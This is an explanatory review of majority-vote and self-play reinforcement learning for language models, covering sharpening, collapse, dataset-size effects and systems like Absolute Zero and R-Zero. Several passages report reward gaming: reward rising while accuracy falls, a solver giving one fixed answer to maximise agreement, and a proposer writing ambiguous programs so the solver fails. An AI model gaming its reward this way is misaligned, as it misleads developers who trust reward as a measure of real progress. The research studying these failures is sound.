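Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the effect on a problem with two possible answers and three samples per update. With GRPO, three identical answers give no signal. A split of two against one moves the log-odds of a correct answer toward the majority, by the same amount whatever the success rate p. The chances of the two kinds of split are

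two right, one wrong: 3p²(1 − p)

one right, two wrong: 3p(1 − p)²

The difference is 3p(1 − p)(2p − 1). With constant factors moved into the learning rate η, the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)) change on average by

dz/dt = η · F, where F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Ding shows that a plain policy gradient leads to the same formula, although there the unanimous groups supply all of the drift.

F is zero at p = 0, 1/2 and 1. The balance at one-half is unstable, like that of a ball on top of a hill. Slightly above it, F is positive and p rises toward 1. Slightly below it, F is negative and p falls toward 0. Suppose problem A starts at 60 percent and problem B at 40 percent. Solving the equation gives:

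| Training time (units of 1/η) | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average reward on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.76 |
| 6.7 | 70% | 30% | 0.79 |
| 12.5 | 80% | 20% | 0.84 |
| 22.0 | 90% | 10% | 0.91 |

The reward is the average share of samples that agree with the majority, and it rises identically on both problems. A developer who watches only the reward would think the model had improved equally on both, but average accuracy stays at 50 percent.

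Taking more samples doesn't move the balance point. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or a small sample may misrepresent which answer is most likely. Extra samples reduce only the second. Increasing the vote from three samples to 25 raises its accuracy from 65 to 85 percent on problem A and lowers it from 35 to 15 percent on problem B.

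### When there are many possible answers

Most mathematics problems have more than two possible answers, so the most common answer can have less than half the votes. The correct answer only has to be more frequent than any single wrong answer. If the model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and four wrong answers 20, 20, 15 and 15 percent of the time, the right answer wins. If one wrong answer has 35 percent, the right answer loses, even though its share is still 30 percent.

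He and colleagues show that training to the optimum on one round's votes multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If that factor is 2 and the vote always finds the leading answer, the right answer in the first problem rises from 30 percent to 46, 63 and then 77 percent over three rounds. In the second problem, the right answer falls from 30 percent to 22, 15 and then 9 percent, while the wrong answer rises from 35 to 81 percent.

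This process is called sharpening because it moves probability toward answers the model already favours. He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's probability approaches 1 if it stays in the lead and every update makes it more probable. The proof therefore assumes that training never turns a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. To see how often that happens, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 single problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confident answers. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. Two problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

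The minimum success rate depends on how widely the errors are spread. If n wrong answers are equally common, the right answer leads whenever the success rate p is above 1/(n + 1). Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, measured the spread for three models that read charts. When the leading answer was wrong, it typically accounted for two-thirds to three-quarters of all wrong answers. When errors are that concentrated, the success rate must be roughly 40 percent or more for the right answer to lead.

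### One threshold for each problem

In majority-vote training, each problem has its own threshold, so there is no single success rate above which training works for a model. The result for a whole dataset depends on how many problems lie above and below their thresholds and how much the model's accuracy on each can change. If training affected each problem independently until the model gave only the answer that was most common at the start, its final accuracy would equal the share of problems on which that answer was correct. Average accuracy would rise only if that share exceeded the model's initial pass@1.

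Measurements of voting without training show how often the most common answer can be wrong. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, sampled nine answers to each problem in MATH-500. The most common answer was wrong on 28.4 percent of the problems for GPT-4.1-mini and on 27.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each model gave the right answer at least once on some of these problems, which made up 6.6 percent of the full set.

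Taking the most common answer can lower accuracy on most problems and still raise the average. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared single answers with the most common of 64 answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B, yet average accuracy rose from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama. This can happen because the gain on one question can be larger than the loss on another. If a model gets a question right 20 percent of the time, voting can lower its accuracy by at most 20 points, but if the right answer is the most common one at 40 percent, voting can raise accuracy by 60 points.

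The model's own behaviour is a poor guide to which problems the vote gets right, which makes it hard for a developer to train only on those problems. When Qwen's samples agreed most strongly, their answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6 percent, lower than when its samples agreed least. Bahuguna also measured how strongly Qwen preferred each chosen letter over the next best, and found no clearer preference in samples with the right answer than in samples with a wrong answer to the same question.

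Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can generally identify a wrong majority answer without outside information, and their own method deals only with sampling error. *Dual Consensus* (2026) adds a second vote after the model has partly unlearned its most common answer, and prefers answers that do well in both votes. It proves that this method finds the correct answer if correct answers survive the unlearning much better than wrong ones. That assumption serves as the outside information, and it would fail for a misconception firmly embedded in the model.

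### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. ran the fullest test of prolonged training with a majority-vote reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and compared the results with training on the true answers. At first, the majority-vote run matched or beat the true-answer run on three competition benchmarks. Later, its reward kept rising, but both its benchmark scores and the share of its rewards that matched the true answers fell.

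The same rise and fall appeared with four other rewards that the model generates for itself, all based on its confidence. They failed in different ways:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, because every extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities.
- Two rewards for low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.
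- Majority vote and "self-certainty", which measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform, degraded most slowly.

He and colleagues tuned four training settings across the five rewards, and the model eventually degraded under nearly every combination. With the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

The timing of the collapse depended heavily on the base model. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost no rewards were correct by step 200, whereas a model of the same size fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept its reward accuracy above 80 percent. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version improved for a while before collapsing. He and colleagues conclude that the base model, rather than engineering choices, determines when collapse occurs, and they use the timing to predict how much a model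 would gain from training on true answers. Their conclusion is a little too strong, because the number of samples per question and the size of each update also shifted the timing considerably. Model size is not the deciding factor either, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed sooner than the much smaller Qwen model.

### Why a small dataset is safer

The number of training problems also affected stability. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 updates of 32 problems each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, and the runs with 32 problems never collapsed while those with 512 always did. Repetition was evidently not the cause, since the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about 37 times in the set of 512.

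He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 updates on 32 problems, the KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the base model's was 0.057. With 512 problems, it was about twice as large. This also helps explain why test-time training tends to be safe, since test sets are often small. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 improved the model's scores on them without a collapse.

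Neither the balance point nor simple memorization explains the result of one of their experiments. They selected 32 problems on which the base model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40 percent of the votes. In the first steps of training, only one or two of the votes were right, and after 100 steps none were. Yet the model's scores rose on two other competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, although the theory for single problems predicts that it would learn only to repeat its mistakes.

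Memorization could explain why those scores didn't fall, but not why they rose. He and colleagues argue that sharpening carries over to other problems, where the model's most common answers are more often right. To support this, they trained the model separately on each of six problems with mostly wrong rewards, and each time its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. But these were favourable test cases, because they were the same two problems whose answers had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly.

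Even when the most common answer is wrong, the vote gives some useful feedback. If 40 percent of samples give that answer and 5 percent give the right one, the other 55 percent are wrong answers that correctly receive no reward, including any that are unfinished or badly formatted. Learning to finish and format answers would help on any test. Qwen models' earlier gains from random rewards are another reason to interpret the improvement cautiously.

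### How wrong votes can cancel out

The theory for single problems leaves out that all problems share one network. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measured the effect of this sharing by recording the update that each answer would cause. In practical batches, each problem contributed less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch contributed the rest.

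In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The update from the whole batch, including the wrong votes, still pushed the model toward the right answer on 82 percent of those problems. Correct rewards push the network in a common direction across problems, while the errors push in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. Across five models, the average majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, within the margin of error.

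Errors in the rewards stop canceling out when they follow a pattern. Flipping 30 percent of the true rewards at random preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length destroyed it. Egashira and colleagues found the same contrast between random and learnable errors in their flawed verifiers.

The result also explains how majority-vote training can do better than independent sharpening would allow. In one TTRL experiment cited in the same work, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 after training was higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training, which was 66.4 percent. But the agreement between the two updates holds only at a given moment, and a model trained on true answers still finished ahead. The votes also may not become more reliable during training. In a run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B described in *TRUER* (2026),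 the share of correct rewards was 94.67 percent at the start and 94.21 percent at the end.

The results on the 32 problems with wrong majorities are still only partly explained. These problems had almost no correct votes to outweigh the wrong ones, so any benefit must have come from something the model can learn from both right and wrong votes.

### A bias that spreads between problems

Sharing a network can also spread an error. Ding offers a theory of why collapse needs many problems, based on N questions that all have the same two possible answers, say yes and no. Half lean toward yes and half toward no. The log-odds of yes on question i are

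zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that question alone and v is shared by all of them, like a general habit of saying yes. The number λ sets how strongly the habit affects each question. Training then changes the log-odds by

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) · F(zᵢ) + ηλ² · (average of F over all questions)

The first term is the sharpening that comes from training on the question itself. It slows as N grows because each question gets a smaller share of the training. The second term is the effect of the shared habit, which is trained by the signal from every question and doesn't weaken as N grows.

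As long as the two halves balance, the average of F is zero. Random sampling soon upsets the balance and shifts all the log-odds slightly toward, say, yes. The shift grows or shrinks according to the slope of F:

F′ = p(1 − p) · [1/2 − 6(p − 1/2)²]

The slope is positive when p, the probability of yes, is between about 0.21 and 0.79. Within that range, a push toward yes strengthens the drift of questions that lean toward yes and weakens that of the others, so the shift reinforces itself. Outside the range, the model is nearly certain of its answers and the shift shrinks.

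The outcome depends on a race. Each question sharpens until it leaves the undecided range, and until then the common shift keeps growing. More questions mean slower sharpening, which gives the shift more time to overturn the minority. Collapse, in which every question gets the same answer, occurs above a critical number of questions:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

Here δ is the size of the initial random shift, F(a) is the drift at the starting log-odds a, and F* = 0.096 is the drift at the edge of the undecided range.

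Ding tested the formula in simulations where 80 percent of the initial majority answers were right. The numerator is hard to derive exactly, but a fitted value of about 2.6 worked across most conditions. With λ = 0.1 and a model that gives its preferred answers a probability of 62 percent, the formula predicts a critical number of about 510, and the transition in the simulation came at 536. Accuracy stayed near 80 percent below that point but fell to 50 percent above it, while the reward rose to 0.999. The critical number increased with the model's initial confidence in its preferred answers, from 189 at 54 percent confidence to 8,740 at 75 percent.

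Models that began with more than 79 percent confidence never collapsed. In 288 such runs, no question's answer changed, even with thousands of questions and much longer training. Correctness does not appear in the formula for this threshold, so a hesitant model can collapse even if it is mostly right, and a confident model that is mostly wrong is stable and stays wrong. Collapse can still occur when a model is confident on most questions but undecided on the rest. It occurred at about 14,700 questions when 30 percent of them began near an even split and the others began at 88 percent confidence.

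### A test on a small network

Ding then tested the theory on a very small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Brief training with correct labels brought the model's accuracy to between 82 and 92 percent before majority-vote training began.

Ding's experiments supported the central idea. One version of the network gave opposite answers when the two halves of the input were swapped, so it could not have a general bias toward yes. It never collapsed in 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared bias back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. The ordinary version collapsed more often when there were more training problems and when the starting model was less confident.

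The numerical predictions did poorly. One ordinary network was so confident at the start that the theory predicted almost no growth of a common shift, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A simulation based on measurements of the initial network was used to predict whether most runs would collapse, and it was right for 71 percent of 154 combinations of network and dataset size. Predicting collapse every time would have been right for 73 percent. The simulation was better at ranking the combinations by risk of collapse, but nearly all of its errors were collapses it failed to predict.

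Some errors arose because training changed how strongly the problems influenced one another, which the theory treats as fixed. This doesn't explain the errors in the ordinary networks, where that influence changed little. The theory's suggested remedy, a bonus for keeping yes and no equally common, stopped the network from giving one answer to everything. But accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on a different rule unrelated to the task.

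Ding's mechanism therefore plausibly explains the dataset-size effect, but the formula can't yet be used for prediction. Ding did not test it on a pretrained language model. The position of the simulated transition also depends on λ. Setting λ = 0.1 puts it at 536 questions, which looks close to the change that He and colleagues saw between 128 and 512, but nobody has measured λ in their model.

### Charts that the model misreads

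Khanbayov and Kurban found a case where training on the majority answer was clearly harmful. They drew the same data as several differently styled charts, so any change in the model's answer had to come from the style. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, answered the same question about eight versions of each chart, and its most common answer became the training label. The training set had 250 questions on bar, line and scatter charts, and the test set included 100 on pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes.

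In all five runs, the model's answers on the new chart types became more consistent but less accurate. Its single-chart accuracy fell by 8.4 to 18.8 points, and the accuracy of its majority vote fell by 10.4 to 27.2 points. On the chart types used in training, single-chart accuracy fell in three runs and rose by a point or less in the other two. Part of the loss on new chart types may come from fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples rather than from wrong labels. The result still fits the earlier measurement that this model's errors concentrate on one wrong reading. A majority vote is most likely to be wrong in that case, and the level of agreement is least likely to reveal the error. The experiment covers one model and one set of artificial charts.

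### Learning from the majority's reasoning

Evidence in favour of consensus training comes from a method that uses more than the winning answer. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, train a model as follows:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and the most common answer wins the vote.
2. From the solutions that reach this answer, the method picks the one the model was most confident in.
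3. A frozen copy of the model reads that solution and then computes its own next-token probabilities at every point in all 32 solutions.
4. The model trains to match those probabilities without seeing the chosen solution.

This method gives guidance at every token, even in solutions whose answer was not the most common, while the majority-vote reward gives one number for a whole solution. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy on 83 AMC problems rose from 66.0 to 76.5 percent, while TTRL reached 70.3 percent. A version whose frozen copy read solutions with verified answers reached 76.9 percent. Across seven models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose in 34 of 35 combinations.

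Gkountouras and colleagues sorted 1,493 results, each for one model on one problem, by the state of the vote before training:

| Most common answer | Share of votes | Results | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Under half | 239 | +21.5 |
| Right | Half or more | 875 | +4.3 |
| Wrong | Under half | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong | Half or more | 41 | −3.0 |

The largest gains came on problems where the right answer was the most common but didn't have a majority of the votes. Results improved slightly on problems where the model weakly favored a wrong answer, presumably because of what it learned from other problems. Losses occurred only where the model was confident in a wrong answer, which made up less than 3 percent of the results. Chart reading didn't have this advantage because its errors were concentrated.

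The training method matters as well as the votes. Ordinary fine-tuning on solutions that reached the majority answer raised accuracy on the same AMC problems from 66.0 to only 66.5 percent. The new method also went somewhat beyond sharpening, since it raised the share of AMC problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 85.5 to 90.4 percent and majority-vote accuracy from 83.1 to 85.5 percent.

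On GPQA Diamond, the outcome depends heavily on the base model. In Bahuguna's test, voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by less than 3 points. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a smaller but newer model, scored 43.9 percent with single answers and 62.1 percent by voting. This larger gap left much more room for training to improve single-answer accuracy, which the new method raised to 54.6 percent. Gkountouras and colleagues therefore recommend consensus training when a model's majority vote is clearly more accurate than its single answers. Checking this directly requires a small set of labelled problems.

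A second round with fresh solutions added at most one point, and a third reversed the improvement. When Gkountouras and colleagues used TTRL to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 339 mixed mathematics problems, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 similarly peaked at 41.4 percent, then slipped to 39.4 percent by the end. A developer would need labelled problems to know when to stop training.

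## When the model plays against itself or sets its own problems

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level by training only on games against itself. It began with random network weights, so its first moves were random. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it won a match against that program by 100 games to 0. A similar program that learned from human games was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

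In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then removed the parts of the method specific to Go. The resulting program, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, each from random play. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest existing programs, after four hours of training. The finished version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. These two programs are the best counterexample to the idea that a model must be competent before it can learn from its own outputs.

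### Why random play was a workable start

A program that plays against itself cannot be too weak to win. Every game of Go has one winner and one loser, so the success rate is 0.5 whether both sides play at random or brilliantly. Chess also has draws, but wins and losses remain equally common. A random player that practised against the chess engine Stockfish would lose every game and learn nothing, like a language model that never solves any of its training problems. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as learning from the strongest player in the world, itself, but in the first hours that opponent was useful because it was equally weak.

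The rules also score every finished game without error, so the program has a perfect external check from the first day.

The last ingredient is search. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero explored 1,600 simulated continuations, and the network then trained to imitate the moves that the search selected, as in expert iteration. As in Hex, search helps even an untrained network because the rules score finished positions. Presumably the network learns to evaluate late positions before earlier ones, since the search can reach the end of the game from them. Even at the end of training, search still gave the network a far better player to imitate. The final version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program.

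Few language tasks offer all of these advantages. Software can test code or check a formal proof, but no rule scores an essay. A competition problem doesn't become easier when a weaker model attempts it. Search is harder because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and a half-written answer is difficult to evaluate, so most training loops just sample several complete answers. A problem written by a language model may also be ambiguous or have no answer, whereas any Go position reachable by legal moves is worth playing from.

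### Absolute Zero: problems that software can check

A language model can get something like an equal opponent by setting its own problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have one model play two roles, a proposer that writes programming problems and a solver that attempts them. Each problem is built from a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. Suppose the program adds up the even numbers in a list, the input is [3, 4, 6] and the output is 10. This gives three kinds of task:

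- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output, 10.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input. The answer [10] also counts, because the check is whether the program returns 10.
- In induction, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on hidden pairs.

The proposer writes a program and an input, and a code executor (software that runs Python) computes the output, so the answer key can be right even when the model cannot solve its own problem. The executor rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. It also checks the solver's answers.

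The proposer earns a reward that depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, although the formula pays most for a problem that the solver gets right only once. Their description is correct on average, because the solver will usually fail every attempt at a very hard problem. If the true success rate is p and the solver makes n attempts, the expected reward is

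(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts per problem, the proposer's expected reward peaks at 0.65 when p, the solver's chance of success on each attempt, is about 0.26. The expected reward is 0.50 at p = 0.5 and only 0.07 at p = 0.01. This encourages the proposer to write problems that the solver can sometimes solve, which are the ones the solver can learn from.

Language models still don't start from nothing, as AlphaGo Zero did. A network with random weights would almost never write a working program, so Zhao and colleagues began with pretrained models. They supplied one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and note that the models could have started without it. Average scores before and after training, in percent, were:

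| Base model | Code | Mathematics | Overall gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |

Every model improved, so the experiment does not establish a minimum level of competence. Within the Qwen family, larger models gained more, and almost all of the difference came from mathematics, which none of them had practised in the loop. The Llama model gained least, although it has more parameters than two of the Qwen models. Its starting score on code was about half of theirs, which suggests that initial skill at the task matters more than size. Ordinary reinforcement learning on curated problems also helped it little, raising its average by just 4.5 points.

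Some of these gains may come from ability that any further training would have brought out. Self-play raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 39.8 to 46.8 percent overall, but the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions already scored 46.7 percent. The self-play model, however, reached its score without any human-written problems or answers.

Training the proposer contributed surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for new problems, the overall score was 45.4 percent, which preserved four-fifths of the full gain. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, replaced the proposer's reward with one that peaks at a success rate of exactly one-half, and validation accuracy fell by 2 percent. The method evidently does not depend heavily on the exact difficulty target.

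### R-Zero: problems without an answer key

A code executor cannot check a word problem. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore use the solver's most common answer as the correct one. They start with two copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each one ten times. If a is the share of answers that match the most common one, the challenger's reward is

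1 − 2|a − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. In each round the challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven of the ten answers agree. Average scores on mathematics benchmarks, in percent, were:

| Round | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
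| Before training | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 |
| 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger size delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. The smallest model peaked in the first round and the largest in the third. Yet the smallest model gained the most, and after four rounds all three were still well above their starting points. Competence affected how long the loop kept helping, but even a model with 0.6 billion parameters was competent enough to benefit from it.

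Inaccurate labels probably explain much of the decline. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The solver's majority answer was right on 79 percent of the first set, 69 percent of the second and 63 percent of the third. The questions also became harder, since the solver from the first round scored 59 percent on the first set and 47 percent on the third. A challenger rewarded for disagreement is trained to produce the questions on which a vote is least reliable, whether they are hard or just badly written.

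The agreement filter removes some of the bad questions. With the filter, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's general reasoning score from 26.3 percent to 31.2 percent. Without it, the score rose to only 26.7 percent.

R-Zero did better than Absolute Zero in mathematics in the short run despite its unreliable labels, perhaps because it trains directly on mathematics. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-4B, R-Zero scored 49.9 percent and Absolute Zero scored 46.4 percent. Self-play doesn't always lead to an early decline. *MM-Zero* (2026), a self-play system for models that also read images, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 50.7 to 54.1 percent in three rounds and to 56.6 percent in five.

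### "Survive or Collapse"

In Absolute Zero, the executor rejects invalid problems and checks answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated these two jobs to find out which one keeps training stable. They used Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a Python program and an input, and the solver predicted the output.

With the filter on, a problem entered the training pool only if the program ran successfully and gave the same output twice, but with it off, any response in a readable format could enter. The solver was rewarded either for matching the true output or for agreement, meaning the share of its 16 answers that were the same. The proposer's reward was the solver's failure rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

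Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables, in which an expression can have only one output. With x = 3 and y = 4, for example, ADD(x, y) is always 7. The base model started at about 14 percent on the Python task and 53 percent on the small language. Accuracy after training, in percent, was:

| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Small language |
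|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71 | 61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Own claim | True output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

On Python, every run with the filter improved and every run without it collapsed. With the filter on, a solver rewarded only for agreement among its own answers did almost as well as one rewarded for matching true outputs. Presumably the model's most common answer is usually right when the program is short and well behaved.

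The runs without the filter failed in two ways. With the agreement reward, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, whatever the program did. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to 1 and its accuracy close to 0. With the true-output reward, the proposer began to write programs whose output depends on arbitrary details, such as the order in which Python prints the members of a set. The solver could not learn from these outputs, even though the check compared answers correctly.

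Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is sufficient for stability and that no reward they tested is sufficient without it. The second claim holds for Python but not for the small language, where solvers trained on true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy even without a filter, because the language cannot produce ambiguous problems. The problems need to be valid, and a filter is one way to ensure this.

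They also describe as a paradox that, among runs with the agreement reward and no filter, the one whose proposer used true outputs collapsed faster. They attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge more easily. The paradox concerns only speed, since on the small language the run with true outputs finished higher than the other, at 38 percent compared with 18.

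### Collapse with a filter that is mostly right

In another set of runs, Pu and colleagues let the filter admit a fraction ε of the invalid programs along with every valid one. The solver was rewarded for agreement, and the proposer's reward used the proposer's own claims. Accuracy on the Python task was 67.4 percent at ε = 0, 66.8 percent at 0.05 and 65.1 percent at 0.20, then 0.4 percent at 0.40. An average over a broader mix of tests did not show the collapse, because at ε = 0.40 it was still slightly above its starting value. The gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training gave an earlier warning, rising from 0.16 to 0.44 at ε = 0.05.

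The filter's true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is ε, so J = 1 − ε. Training therefore collapsed at J = 0.6, far above J = 0, where Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that learning reverses. This doesn't refute the theory, because its J measures how well a verifier separates correct answers from wrong ones. Here, J measures how well a filter separates valid problems from invalid ones, and the reward for each answer depends on agreement. The reward can therefore favour wrong answers even when the filter is fairly accurate.

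A loop that creates its own problems has less room for error because training changes how many of the problems are bad. With a fixed set of problems, the share of faulty ones stays the same. Suppose instead that a fraction b of the proposer's problems are invalid. The invalid share of those that pass the filter is

bε / (1 − b + bε)

| Invalid proposals | Admitted share invalid, ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.20 | ε = 0.40 |
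|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 2% | 4% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 29% |
| 90% | 31% | 64% | 78% |

The same filter with ε = 0.40 can produce training data that is 4 percent or 78 percent invalid, depending on the proposer. In Pu and colleagues' set-up, the proposer's reward is highest when the solver always fails, and a problem with no right answer is an easy way to make it fail. Invalid problems can therefore make up a growing share of the pool. Only ε = 0 keeps the invalid share at zero whatever the proposer writes. As an additional safeguard, Absolute Zero gives its proposer no reward for a problem that the solver never gets right.

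Exactly how much filter error training can tolerate is uncertain. Pu and colleagues also trained with a perfect filter for 150 steps and then raised ε to 0.05. By step 500, accuracy was 48 percent, compared with 69 percent for the run that kept the perfect filter. Yet the run with ε = 0.05 from the start ended at about 67 percent. It is hard to see why introducing filter errors later should do more damage, so chance differences between runs may be large.

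A strict filter prevented collapse but did not keep the model improving. Late in training with ε = 0, fewer than 1 percent of proposals entered the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the proposer running out of new problems at the right difficulty, since a looser filter did not enlarge the pool until training had already collapsed.

### Loss of variety

A proposer can stop producing new kinds of problems because reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied. Researchers measure this variety by entropy, the average uncertainty in the model's choice of the next token. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69. If one of them has a probability of 99 percent, the entropy is 0.06.

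Chae and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with Absolute Zero's method, and entropy fell during training in both. The proposer role kept more entropy than the solver role. Entropy also stayed higher when they stopped training the 3-billion-parameter model as a proposer, probably because the model then received fewer updates. Zhao and colleagues' result with an untrained proposer suggests that leaving out proposer training may lower accuracy slightly.

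The fall in entropy did not clearly reduce the range of problems the models could solve. Trained models did better than their base models when allowed a few attempts per problem. The base models did better with many attempts, but not by a statistically significant margin. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play is limited to what the base model can already produce. Their formal argument, like Rad and colleagues' similar claim, covers only solutions with exactly zero probability. Still, their measurements show no sign that self-play made new problems solvable.

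### What self-play removes and what it leaves

With self-play, a model can begin training before it can solve any hard problems. It can start with problems it writes itself and sometimes solves, and these can get harder as it improves. It must still be able to write usable problems and solve a few of them. It also needs a sound judge and a supply of valid problems, and newer systems differ mainly in how they provide these.

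*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses commercial optimization software to check problems and answers. The proposer writes a practical decision problem, such as how many tables and chairs a workshop should make, together with a mathematical version of it. The software solves the mathematical version and rejects problems that have no best answer. The solver is given only the version in words and has to find the right answer. The loop also discards problems that the solver always or never gets right.

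After 15 rounds, a model that started as Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 81.6 percent on six benchmarks. The best specialized model in the comparison, trained on 50,000 annotated examples, scored 83.9 percent. Training the proposer mattered more than it did in Absolute Zero, and without it the score was 75.1 percent. When the solver received an all-or-nothing reward instead of partial credit, the score was 68.0 percent.

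The optimization software guarantees a correct answer to the mathematical version of the problem, but the written description may not match that version. For example, if the description omits a limit on the supply of wood, the answer key is wrong for the question the solver reads. Discarding problems that the solver never gets right probably removes many of these mismatches, but it also removes valid problems that are still too hard for the solver.

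For open-ended requests no such software exists. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, train a judge inside the loop, alongside a challenger and a solver. The judge's own scores don't determine what it learns. It trains on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it:

- The solver's answer should beat the challenger's, because only the solver has practised answering.
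- An answer that the models build by splitting the task into smaller parts should beat the solver's direct answer.

With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average on tasks with checkable answers rose from 44.9 to 54.4 percent over ten rounds, and the average on open-ended tasks rose from 9.6 to 20.8 percent. A version with a frozen judge improved at a similar rate for three rounds and then levelled off, finishing at 52.7 and 16.4 percent. In the same tests, R-Zero peaked in the second round.

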